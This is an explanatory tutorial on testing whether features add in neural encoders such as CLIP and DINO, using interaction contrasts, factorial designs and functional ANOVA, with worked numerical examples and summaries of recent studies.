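# Testing whether learned features add: factorial designs and interaction statistics for vision and multimodal models

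## What it means for features to add

An image model is a neural network that turns a picture's pixels into a long list of numbers at each layer. The list for one picture at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many image models are encoders, which end by producing one vector for the whole picture. Other software uses this vector, called the embedding, to search, sort or label pictures.

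Suppose the picture shows a red cube. A good embedding encodes both the object's color and its shape, so a program given only the embedding can identify each. Red and cube are features, meaning properties of the input that researchers think the network represents. The simplest way for one vector to encode both is addition. The activation for a red cube would be the sum of a vector for red, a vector for cube, and a vector for whatever all pictures have in common.

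Work on this question often uses two families of encoder, CLIP and DINO. CLIP, from OpenAI, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption have nearby embeddings in a shared space. To label a picture, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a cube" and measures how similar each one is to the picture's embedding. DINO, from Meta, is self-supervised. It learns from pictures without captions or labels by making the network's outputs agree for different crops of the same picture.

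The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks in general work by addition. Its current wording goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In their formulation, each feature has a direction in activation space, and the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

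There is a theoretical reason to expect features to add, at least approximately. An encoder sees only a tiny fraction of all possible feature combinations in training, but people want the same "cube" classifier to work on cubes of every colour. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that two-valued features must add to meet this requirement. Their proof assumes linear classifiers, standard training, and classifiers that give the same probabilities whichever valid subset of combinations they learned from. Real encoders only partly meet these conditions, so we still need to test whether their features add.

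### Why a readable feature need not add

Most of the evidence people cite for the hypothesis comes from linear probes. To build one, a researcher collects activations for many pictures, labels each picture as red or not red, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's numbers to predict the label. If the sum predicts well on new pictures, red is linearly readable. A separate claim is that red has a direction, meaning that a single vector represents it and more of that vector means more red. Addition is a third claim, about what happens when red and cube occur together.

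*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines addition and readability as separate conditions. Addition means that the activation equals z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. Readability means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation is close to zᵢ. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ need not be the same. Addition does not guarantee readability. When k features from a large set are present at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a sum whose dimension grows roughly in proportion to k, while linear probes need a dimension that grows nearly as k².

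For testing addition, the failure in the other direction matters more. Here are two imaginary encoders with three-number activations.

| Picture | Encoder P | Encoder Q |
|---|---|---|
| grey sphere | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| red sphere | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| grey cube | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| red cube | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |

In both encoders, a probe that reads the first number detects red without error, and a probe that reads the second does the same for cube. The activation for the red cube is the sum of its parts in P but not in Q, where the third number rises to 2 only when the object is both red and a cube. Neither probe reads that number. Subtracting the average activation of Q's grey pictures from that of its red ones gives a "red direction" of (1, 0, 1), which is wrong for both shapes because turning the sphere red leaves the third number unchanged, while turning the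 cube red raises it by 2.

Features can also add when a single feature spans more than one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the *Toy Models* definition had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and that the second was the one that mattered. Hue might need a loop in two or more dimensions, as days of the week seem to in some language models. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gave a definition that allows for this. Each concept has its own map from values to vectors, which can form any shape, and the activation is the sum of the maps' outputs. Under this definition, the vectors for colour can lie on a curve, as long as each colour adds the same vector for cubes as for spheres.

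In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt showed that a linear probe can score highly even on a network that has learned nothing. A sufficiently wide network with random weights computes so many different functions of the input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target. They therefore also ran the probe in reverse, predicting the activation from the properties of the scene rather than the properties from the activation, and measured the fraction of the activation's variance (R²) that the properties account for. In Q, the forward score is perfect but the reverse score is 0.8, because a fifth of the variance comes from the extra jump at the red cube.

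On cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, a regression on a pretrained DINOv3 encoder's activations predicted the twelve position coordinates well, with a forward R² of 0.88. The reverse R², for predicting the activations from the coordinates, was only 0.18. It was 0.02 for an untrained copy of the network, so training greatly increased the share of the variance that the positions explain, but most of the variance remained unexplained. That remainder can come from sources other than interaction. It includes properties left out of the regression, such as the direction each person faces, and it would include a position encoded along a curve even if that position added perfectly to everything else. The reverse R² therefore measures how much of the representation the chosen features account for, and testing whether they add requires a separate measurement.

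A set of probe directions can come from a multiplicative rule. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) started from 192 linear probe directions, one for each pairing of a square with a colour. Probes that build each pairing as a product of a square vector and a colour vector recovered much the same directions. This structure would not have been apparent from the 192 probes alone.

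### What a testable version has to fix

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form was probably false. Known counterexamples to the strong form include the days of the week, which are represented in a circle, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in onion-like layers of different magnitudes.

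The weak form, by contrast, seems impossible to refute. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature in question was never among the "some". They found two new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which cited it to justify linear methods without testing it in the case at hand. They recommend that researchers stop asking whether the hypothesis is true, because they argue that a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

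Each of the four can change the conclusion about whether features add. Neel Nanda and colleagues gave the best-known example of the feature's role in 2023, when they probed a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% at one of the middle layers. The network and the boards were the same, so the difference came from how the feature was defined. The dataset also affects the result. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of word analogies but under 30% of a larger one.

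Lee and colleagues also separate the formation of a representation (whether a linear map can recover the feature from the activation to within a stated error) from its use (whether changing the representation changes the output as it should). Both parts of their definition concern one feature at a time, so encoder Q could satisfy them for red and for cube separately. A claim about addition has to name at least two features and the combinations in which they occur. "CLIP represents colour linearly" is too loose, but an experiment could refute the claim that "in the final embedding of this CLIP model, for rendered pictures of single objects on a plain background, the change from grey to red is the same vector for cubes and spheres".

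### The interaction contrast

The refuting experiment needs four pictures, or better, four groups of pictures. Let A be the change from grey to red and B the change from sphere to cube, and write f for whatever the researcher measures, such as an activation. The interaction contrast is

f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither),

which here means red cube minus red sphere minus grey cube plus grey sphere. If f adds, then f(neither) is some baseline b, f(A) is b + a, f(B) is b + c, and f(both) is b + a + c. Everything cancels. Additivity of the two features means that the contrast is zero. For encoder P it is (0, 0, 0), for encoder Q (0, 0, 2).

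The fourth term, f(neither), is easy to forget, but comparing f(both) with f(A) + f(B) without it counts the baseline twice. The baseline can be large because pictures have much in common, such as a background, a lighting style, or simply being photographs. When the parts are attributes, "neither" means the reference values, grey and sphere, because an object must have some colour and some shape. When the parts are whole objects, it can mean the empty scene.

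The contrast can be rearranged as the shift that red makes on a cube minus the shift that red makes on a sphere. It is zero exactly when the four activations form a parallelogram. The well-known claim that the word vectors for king minus man plus woman land near queen is a claim that one such contrast is about zero. With more than two colours or shapes, there are many contrasts, and a full decomposition into main effects and interactions organises them.

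A linear probe that correctly detects "red or cube, but not both" also proves an interaction. If f adds exactly, the vectors for the red cube and the grey sphere have the same sum as those for the red sphere and the grey cube. No weighted sum of the numbers can then be above a threshold for both pictures in the second pair and below it for both in the first. In Q, the first number plus the second minus the third is such a probe, giving 0, 1, 1, 0 down the table.

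Probes of this kind succeed on language models, even for pointless features such as "either the statement is true or the text contains the word banana, but not both". In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter suggested that the network may produce the either-or property only as a side effect. If the same components help write both features, the features compete, and the vector for A is slightly different when B is present. A probe can detect any systematic difference of this kind. This explanation is a guess, but it describes how an interaction could arise in the activations without anyone designing it, and it suggests that small interactions may be common.

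### Pixels, activations and outputs

The f in the contrast can stand for different things, and people test addition at three places. Results from one place do not transfer to the others.

A researcher can test additivity at the input by averaging two pictures pixel by pixel, such as a red sphere and a grey cube, and checking whether the encoder's vector for the blend lies midway between its vectors for the originals. This measures how the encoder responds to overlaid images, not to a new combination of features such as a red cube. An encoder that was a linear function of the pixels would pass this test perfectly. It would still generally fail the interaction contrast, because painting a sphere red changes a round patch of pixels, painting a cube red changes a patch with corners, and the two changes remain different after a linear map. An encoder can also pass the contrast and fail the blending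 test if it recognises colour and shape through nonlinear processing, then represents each with its own vector and adds the two.

In the activations, the researcher computes the contrast at a chosen layer, using proper pictures of all four combinations. At the output, f is a single number, such as the score the model gives to the label "toy brick". Suppose the score for encoder P, which adds perfectly, is the first number plus the second minus 1, with negative results set to zero. Cut-offs like this occur throughout networks. The four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the contrast is 1 and the output responds only to the combination. Now suppose the score for encoder Q is the first number plus the second. The scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the contrast is zero and the interaction in the activations does not reach the output.

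Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) proved in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that features that add at a layer also add in the output if everything the network does after that layer amounts to a weighted sum plus a constant over the activations tested. The language models they measured never quite met this condition. When they removed and restored sets of features at one layer, some interaction appeared in the output in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, although it was often small. The same reasoning applies between one layer and the next, and to the last step of CLIP, which usually rescales every embedding to length 1. Four vectors that form a parallelogram before the rescaling will usually not form one after it.

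### What rests on the answer

Several widely used tools assume that features add. For example, a steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations as it runs to shift its behaviour, perhaps towards identifying objects as red. If the shift for red depends on the object, a vector measured on spheres will be somewhat wrong for cubes. A vector that detects a feature well can also control it poorly. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) suggested in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that this may happen because a network keeps several copies of a concept in different directions and uses them differently. They also noted that pure addition can't represent which of two animals is on top, because a duck vector plus a capybara vector gives the same sum either way. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must therefore also have some means of binding.

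Explanations that credit each feature with a set amount of a model's output assume that the features' effects add. If the effects of the features "red" and "cube" do not add, there is no single correct amount to credit to red, because its effect depends on whether a cube is present.

Whether features add matters most for the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a constant plus a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The sum is built into its design, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the original network adds features. In Smith's example, a model represents coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries would describe it, but an autoencoder with enough spare entries can learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and reconstruct everything just as well. It could likewise give encoder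 Q's red cube its own entry.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether dictionary entries add in language models. If they do, the entries active for "shovel" should stay active for "yellow shovel", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The study used 200 such phrases with up to five adjectives each, and found that entries active for the bare noun dropped out as the description grew. The autoencoder may explain part of this result, because its entries switch off below a threshold, and the underlying activations could be closer to additive than the dictionary entries suggest. Testing this requires computing the contrast on the activations themselves.

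## Building the set of composite inputs

The four groups of pictures in an interaction contrast form the smallest factorial design. Factors are the properties a researcher deliberately varies, levels are the values of each factor, and a cell is one combination of levels.

Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace factorial designs to agricultural field experiments at Rothamsted in England in the 1840s, and their theory to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates. Fisher argued that changing one factor at a time gives no information about interactions, because detecting an interaction requires testing a factor both with and without the other. He also thought that conclusions hold more widely when other conditions vary during the experiment.

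A design with two levels per factor tests only one parallelogram. Changing grey to red might shift the encoder's output in the same way for cubes and spheres even if changing grey to green does not, so a thorough test uses more levels. The levels also have to produce clearly different outputs. If the outputs for two shades of red are nearly identical, every contrast between them will be close to zero whether or not features add.

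The number of cells is the product of the number of levels in each factor, so it grows quickly. Uselis and colleagues studied compositional generalization with a fully crossed set of rendered animals. The set has 64 backgrounds, 68 characters, 3 sizes and 3 textures, which makes 39,168 pictures, one for each cell.

### Crossing and confounding

Features tend to occur together in ordinary data, so their effects are confounded. If most of the red objects in a photo collection are cubes but few of the grey ones are, subtracting the model's average representation of grey objects from its average representation of red ones gives a vector that partly encodes cube shape.

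Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a case of confounding in language models. Researchers have often looked for a direction in activation space that separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. But a model usually endorses its correct answers when asked about them, so the direction might track the model's own judgement instead. Lu collected answers to mathematics and film questions from four models, asked each model whether its answer was correct, and kept only the confident judgements. Lu then sorted the answers into four cells, by whether the answer was correct and whether the model judged it correct.

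| | Model judges the answer correct | Model judges the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Let the letters also stand for the average activation in each cell. The main effect of correctness is ½[(A − C) + (B − D)], and the main effect of judgement is ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]. Their sum is A − D, so the obvious comparison, between the two cells where the judgement matches the facts, mixes two effects that the factorial contrasts separate. A − D can't reveal an interaction either, since any interaction contributes equally to A and D and cancels.

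Comparing cells B and C shows whether correctness or the model's judgement dominates. Lu fitted a direction to correctness labels alone, on one subject, and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed (C) above correct answers that it rejected (B). A random answer from C outscored a random answer from B 57% to 87% of the time, depending on the test. After Lu separated the two effects, in all eight tests the judgement direction carried over to the other subject and the correctness direction ranked answers worse than chance.

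Unequal cells can produce this kind of mixing. If a model endorses most of its correct answers, the average over correct answers is largely an average over endorsed ones. Weighting the cells equally removes the mixing if no cell is empty, but it does not guarantee a usable direction. Lu's correctness contrast weighted the cells equally and still failed on the other subject. Even on new questions from the same subject, it beat chance in only one of eight cases. Lu also had to search for answers in B and C, whereas a graphics program can generate equal numbers of red spheres and red cubes.

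### All the cells or a fraction

With many factors, a researcher may be able to afford only some of the cells. The choice of cells then determines which effects remain separable. Suppose the factors are colour (red or grey), shape (cube or sphere) and position (left or right), and the budget allows four of the eight cells:

- red cube, left
- red sphere, right
- grey cube, right
- grey sphere, left

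Although every level occurs twice and every pair of levels occurs once, no analysis of these four cells can separate the main effect of colour from the interaction between shape and position. The main effect of colour is the average of the top two cells minus the average of the bottom two. The top two are also the cells where cubes are on the left or spheres on the right, and the bottom two are the reverse, so the same subtraction estimates the interaction. Statisticians call these two effects aliased.

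Fractional designs are generally safer with more factors. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial of six changes to the feedback that hospital staff receive, which used 32 of the 64 combinations. This fraction aliased main effects and two-factor interactions only with higher-order interactions, which are often small. But in a worked example in the online textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs*, five factors share 16 runs, and the interaction of B with C is aliased with that of D with E. That might be acceptable for estimating main effects, but testing additivity requires separating the interactions. Connor and Young (1961), in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels*, published designs that keep all main effects and two-factor interactions separable, assuming higher-order interactions are negligible.

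A random sample of cells is another option. In their probing experiments, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 pictures from each of three much larger grids, using each combination at most once and keeping the levels of every factor equally common. A random draw is unlikely to alias two effects completely, but it leaves small accidental correlations among them. When rendering takes little compute and there are few factors, full crossing avoids these correlations.

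### Replicates and balance

Encoders normally give the same vector every time they process the same picture, so running a picture twice adds no information. A replicate has to be a different picture from the same cell, with, for example, different lighting or a slightly different camera angle. Without replicates, a researcher can't tell an interaction between red and cube from an effect of the particular red cube picture in the set. The number of replicates needed depends on how much these details change the activation.

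Using the same details in every cell helps cancel their contributions from the contrast. For example, if each of the four cells contains one picture with the wooden floor and one with the tiled floor, the floor's contribution cancels exactly, provided it is additive. If the researcher draws floors at random for each cell, it cancels only on average.

Factors outside the grid can also create a spurious interaction. A square has about 27% more area than a disc of the same width. A red square therefore has more red pixels than a red disc, and an encoder that tracked only the amount of red would produce a nonzero interaction contrast between colour and shape. Matching the areas fixes this but makes the widths unequal, so the safest course is to render both versions and see whether the result changes.

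Position, background and number of objects need the same care. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) compared CLIP embeddings of photographs with the labels of the objects in them, and found that the similarity to each label fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the photographs were about as similar to the labels as pictures of random noise were. If pictures with a dog also tend to contain more objects, the apparent effect of the dog will include the effect of the extra objects.

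### What stands in for "absent"

When the parts are whole objects, the researcher must choose what replaces a missing object, and leaving its place empty is only one option.

Drug trials use placebos. In ISIS-2, a heart attack trial that Walwyn and colleagues describe, 17,187 patients received either the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase or a placebo, and either aspirin or a placebo. Patients in the "neither" cell received two placebos, so their treatment differed from the other patients' only in the active drugs.

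There is no fully neutral way to remove an object from an image. Deleting a cube from a scene also deletes its shadow, uncovers the background behind it and reduces the number of objects. Covering the cube with a grey patch keeps the covered area constant, but the encoder may represent the patch as an object. Replacing the cube with another object, such as a cone, keeps the number of objects constant, but the experiment then tests whether the effects of swapping objects add.

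A stand-in does not affect the contrast if it contributes the same vector in every scene, because that vector cancels. If the stand-in interacts with the other object, the contrast also includes that interaction. Repeating the test with a different stand-in is an easy check. A separate problem is that patches and gaps can make a picture unlike anything in the training data.

Text has the same difficulty. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) crossed three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency in prompts to language models. Each factor included a "none" option that left words out, so prompts with more constraints were also longer. For one combination, GPT-4o-mini solved 12.2 percentage points fewer programming problems than the separate effects predicted. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that length may account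 for some of this. In captions, "a cube" is a poor substitute for "a grey cube" because it doesn't specify the colour.

### Ways to make a composite

The method of combining the parts determines the null hypothesis, meaning the result to expect if the parts add.

| Composite | How a researcher makes it | Expected result if the parts add | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scene | A graphics program draws the chosen objects and attributes | The interaction contrast is zero | Shadows, overlaps, unequal areas |
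| Templated caption | Words fill the slots of a fixed sentence | The contrast is zero in the text encoder | Word order, sentence length |
| Generated photograph | An image generator follows a prompt | The contrast is zero | Swapped or missing attributes, backgrounds that change with the object |
| Collage | An editor pastes a cut-out object onto a background | The contrast is zero, with a blank canvas as "neither" | Hard edges, hidden background |
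| Transparent blend | A program averages two pictures pixel by pixel | The embedding is halfway between the originals | Says nothing about sums |

Of the common rendered datasets, dSprites contains flat white shapes on black, so it can test shape against position or size but not against colour. MPI3D shows an object on a robot arm, in real photographs as well as renderings. CLEVR has coloured solids on a plain surface, and PUG uses a game engine to make more realistic scenes. Each kind of composite has its own flaws, so a result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) tested one claim about two-object scenes on captions, CLEVR, PUG and generated photographs.

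Collages need particular care with the baseline. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) embedded an object alone, a background alone and the two together, each as a vector of length 1. It then measured the cosine similarity between the composite's vector and the sum of the other two. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. CLIP and SigLIP2, a similar encoder from Google, scored higher than encoders trained only on images.

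This score has no "neither" term, so whatever all pictures share can inflate it. If every pair of picture embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the sum of two embeddings would have a similarity of 0.84 to the embedding of a third, unrelated picture. Researchers should therefore either compare the score with scores for mismatched objects and backgrounds, or first subtract the embedding of a blank canvas from all three vectors.

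### Sums and averages

Transparent blends can't test whether the full effects of two pictures add, because a 50/50 blend of a cube picture and a sphere picture contains each at half strength. Suppose the encoder were a linear function of the pixels plus a baseline b, giving b + a for the cube picture and b + c for the sphere picture. The blend would then give b + ½a + ½c, which is the average of the two embeddings, rather than b + a + c, which is the baseline plus both full effects.

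Industrial chemists call this a mixture experiment. NIST's *What is a mixture design?* explains that the proportions in a mixture must add up to one, and that the response is assumed to depend on those proportions and not on the total amount. In one of NIST's worked examples, two pure ingredients have average responses of 11.7 and 9.4, and a half-and-half blend averages 15.3. The blend's response is above the average of the two ingredients (10.55) but below their sum (21.1), so the interaction is positive if the null hypothesis is averaging and negative if it is addition.

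To test sums in pixel space, a researcher has to vary how much of each picture is included. Four suitable inputs are a black canvas, the cube picture at half brightness, the sphere picture at half brightness, and the sum of the two half-bright pictures. This sum is the ordinary blend, and the other three inputs supply the remaining terms of the contrast.

Scenes with several objects have the same ambiguity. Imagine an encoder that gives (0, 0) for an empty scene, (4, 0) for a cube and (0, 4) for a sphere. A scene with both gives (4, 4) if the encoder sums over objects and (2, 2) if it averages over them. If every scene in the experiment contains exactly two objects, an averaging encoder with object vectors of (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives the same results as a summing encoder with (2, 0) and (0, 2). The researcher has to estimate the object vectors from these scenes, so the data fit both rules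 equally well. Scenes with zero, one and two objects distinguish the rules, because the contrast is (0, 0) for the summing encoder and (−2, −2) for the averaging one.

This matters for interpreting Uselis and colleagues' work on two-object scenes. In their plot of CLIP embeddings, scenes with two objects lie roughly on the line between the corresponding scenes with one. They took this as a sign that embeddings are approximately sums, but an average would lie at the midpoint of that line. CLIP also rescales each embedding to length 1, which could bring a sum closer to the line.

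They also edited embeddings by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. When the object vectors were estimated from two-object scenes, a probe identified the objects in edited CLIP embeddings of CLEVR scenes with 98% accuracy. When the vectors came from single-object scenes, the accuracy was 86%. An encoder that averages object vectors would produce this drop, because a swap estimated from single objects would be twice as large as it should be for a pair. Other differences between the single-object and two-object scenes could also produce it.

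### Inputs that really are sums

Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, used images that are exact sums of simpler images, which a rendered red cube is not. A wavelet transform splits a photograph into a blurred version and three pictures of its fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Adding the four pixel by pixel restores the original. They ran each part separately through a vision transformer, a common type of image encoder, and added the four resulting vectors. They then checked whether the model's own classifier, given this sum, still named the object correctly.

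| Model and split | Original photograph | Plain sum | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 4 parts | 79.2% | 13% | 77.5% |
| ViT-L, 4 parts | 80.9% | 18% | 79.7% |
| ViT-B, 7 parts | 83% | 0.5% | 51% |
| ViT-L, 7 parts | 82% | 0.3% | 63% |

The plain sum failed badly, but this is weaker evidence against addition than it looks. If each vector contains a baseline, adding four of them counts it four times. A fairer version would subtract the encoding of a blank picture three times from the sum. The seven-part split would count the baseline seven times, which may be one reason it did even worse.

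The fitted version replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. Purushottamdas and colleagues chose one weight per part, the same for all photographs, to make the classifier's output for the weighted sum match its output for the original. Four weights are too few to overfit thousands of photographs, but fitting them changes the hypothesis being tested. For ViT-B, the weights were 2.02 for the blurred picture and −0.18, 0.43 and 0.18 for the details. If the details all had zero weight, the test would succeed whenever a slightly blurred photograph still looked like the same object, even though nothing had been combined. The baseline should therefore be the accuracy of the blurred picture alone. Other constraints on the weights gave quite different values with nearly the same accuracy, so the weights are weak evidence of how the model combines the parts.

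Sounds add physically, so audio encoders are well suited to such tests. In *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026) synthesised ten-second clips from one to four repeating tones. They added the same tones to two different clips and compared the resulting changes in the embedding by cosine similarity. If the encoder is additive, the two changes are identical, so their similarity is 1 and the interaction contrast is zero. The best encoder, AudioMAE, averaged 0.41, and CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, averaged 0.39. Random vectors scored 0.00. For all but one encoder, the score fell as the clips became more varied, so the choice of clips affects the result.

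Shortening the waveform to 768 numbers scored a perfect 1.00 because that operation is linear. It did poorly on a second test, which measured how well a fitted model could build the embedding from attributes such as pitch and timbre. Additivity over inputs and additivity over features are therefore different properties for sound, as they are for images.

An audio network can be trained so that adding its codes approximates adding the sounds themselves. *Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization* (2025) tested this on songs that are exact sums of vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. When the four parts' codes were added and decoded, the specially trained network produced something close to the full mix, while ordinary networks produced much worse sound. The test compares the mix's code with the plain sum of the parts' codes, so it also requires silence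 to have a code of zero.

### Leaving out one cell

A researcher can also test addition by predicting a combination left out of the fit. The researcher estimates a vector for each colour and each shape from all the other cells, adds the two for the missing cell to the baseline, and compares the prediction with the real activation. The missing cell's colour and shape must each appear in other cells. In a two-by-two design, the prediction for the red cube is red sphere plus grey cube minus grey sphere, and its error is exactly the interaction contrast. In a balanced four-by-four grid, the error is 16/9 times the residual at that cell from an additive fit to all the cells. Leaving cells out therefore only rescales the interaction when the grid is balanced and the fit is purely additive. It is more informative when the data are uneven or the fitted model is flexible.

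In *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a very uneven dataset of real recordings with 1,289 different combinations of sound labels. They held out about a fifth of the combinations at a time and predicted the average embedding of each from the sum of its labels' vectors. For CLAP, the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 to the true embeddings, compared with 0.27 when the labels were shuffled in training. A tougher baseline, which used the embeddings of training combinations with similar labels, reached 0.61, so addition helped, but most of the score could be achieved without it.

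For the speech encoder HuBERT, the additive predictions scored 0.96, no better than shuffled labels (0.96) or similar combinations (0.97). The fit on these recordings had no separate baseline term, which may have hurt the additive predictions for encoders such as HuBERT whose embeddings are all very similar.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Support×Operation Factorization*, applied the leave-one-cell-out method to image encoders. Their grid crossed three places in a picture with three edits: changing the hue, inverting the colours and adding stripes. They measured how each edit changed the encoder's activations. They then trained a small readout network on these changes from eight of the nine cells and tested whether it could name both the place and the edit in the ninth, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. They repeated this for every cell.

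When given the arrangement of the cells in the grid, the readout scored 87% with DINOv3 on simple rendered rooms and 80% on photographs. Part of this performance comes from the readout's design, which estimates the place and the edit separately and then multiplies the results. On the photographs, the same readout scored 57% with a randomly weighted encoder and 50% with raw pixels. Ordinary neural probes mostly scored below chance, presumably because they classified the unfamiliar combination as one they had trained on.

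On scenes from the physics simulator MuJoCo, accuracy was only 45%. Wang and colleagues painted stripes over the finished picture, and these were almost always recognised in the new place. They made hue changes to the object's material before rendering, and these were recognised correctly at most 28% of the time. They could not establish the cause, but how the composites are made may matter as much as the encoder.

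Accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. In a harder version, the readout had to infer the arrangement of the grid. Its accuracy on the MuJoCo scenes appeared to reach 79% when two edits could share an output slot, but fell to 57% when each edit had to have its own. Even a perfect score would show only that an edit remains recognisable in a new place. This is a weaker condition than a zero contrast, because the vector for "red" could differ somewhat between cubes and spheres and still be easy to identify.

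### A complete example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether colour and shape add in the final embedding of a CLIP model. The factors are colour (red, green, blue, yellow), shape (cube, sphere, cone, cylinder) and position (left, right). Crossing them fully gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cells.

For replicates, the researcher renders every cell under the same 20 conditions, which combine five backgrounds, two lighting set-ups, and two size rules (matching the objects' widths or matching their visible areas). This gives 32 × 20 = 640 pictures, with 160 for each colour, 320 for each position, and 40 for each pairing of a colour with a shape. Any two colours and two shapes form a two-by-two contrast. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such contrasts, but only nine are independent. Excluding the red cube means removing it from both positions, which leaves 600 pictures for the fit.

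The researcher adds scenes with an object on each side, because these 640 single-object pictures can't show whether CLIP sums or averages over objects. With 16 possible objects on each side, there are 256 pairs, which makes 5,120 pictures under the same 20 conditions. The empty scene adds ten more, one for each combination of background and lighting, since it has no object to resize. The full set has 5,770 pictures.

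## Splitting activations into main effects and interactions

A grid of four colours and four shapes has 36 interaction contrasts, which are too many to report one by one. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) organises them by splitting the activation in each cell into a part shared by all cells, a part for each factor, and a remainder specific to the combination of colour and shape. The method goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. It needs only averaging and subtraction, so it works on vectors as well as numbers.

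### The split, step by step

The starting point is one activation per cell, averaged over the replicates. With two factors, colour and shape, there are four steps:

1. Average all the cells. This gives the grand mean.
2. For each colour, average the cells with that colour and subtract the grand mean. This gives the colour's main effect.
3. Do the same for each shape.
4. From each cell's activation, subtract the grand mean and the main effects of its colour and shape. What remains is the interaction.

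For example, if an encoder's two-number activations average (3, 2) in the red cells and (2, 2) across all four cells, the main effect of red is the difference, (1, 0). The other terms follow in the same way.

| Cell | Activation | Grand mean | Colour | Shape | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| red ball | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |
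| blue cube | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| blue ball | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In each row, the last four columns add up to the activation. The interaction contrast is (4, 2) − (2, 2) − (2, 0) + (0, 4) = (0, 4). In a two-by-two grid, every interaction term is plus or minus a quarter of the contrast, so either can be computed from the other.

A third factor, such as position, adds more terms. To get the interaction of colour and shape, the researcher averages over positions and then applies the four steps to the resulting table. Averaging over shapes instead gives the interaction of colour and position, and averaging over colours gives the interaction of shape and position. The three-way interaction is what remains of each activation after subtracting the grand mean, the three main effects and the three two-way interactions. It is zero if colour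 and shape interact in the same way on the left as on the right. With k factors there are 2ᵏ terms, counting the grand mean.

### The additive share

In the example, the colour effect has a squared length of 1 in each of the four cells, for a total of 4. Shape contributes 8 and the interaction 4. Together they add up to 16, which equals the sum of the squared distances of the four activations from the grand mean.

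The parts always add up like this on a balanced grid. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a short proof in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, which used functional ANOVA on language models. Each term averages to zero over any factor it depends on. For instance, the effects of red and blue cancel, and so do the interactions of red with cube and red with ball. Of any two different terms, one depends on a factor that the other lacks. The interaction, for example, depends on shape, but the colour effect does not. For a fixed colour, the interaction averages to zero over shapes while the colour effect stays the same, so their inner product also averages to zero. The terms are therefore orthogonal when averaged over the grid, and their squared lengths add as in Pythagoras' theorem. The proof gives every cell equal weight, so it does not cover unbalanced grids or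 grids with empty cells.

Arora and colleagues call a term's share of the total its energy fraction. In the example, the energy fractions are 0.25 for colour, 0.5 for shape and 0.25 for the interaction. The additive share, R², is the sum of the fractions for the main effects:

R² = (4 + 8) / 16 = 0.75

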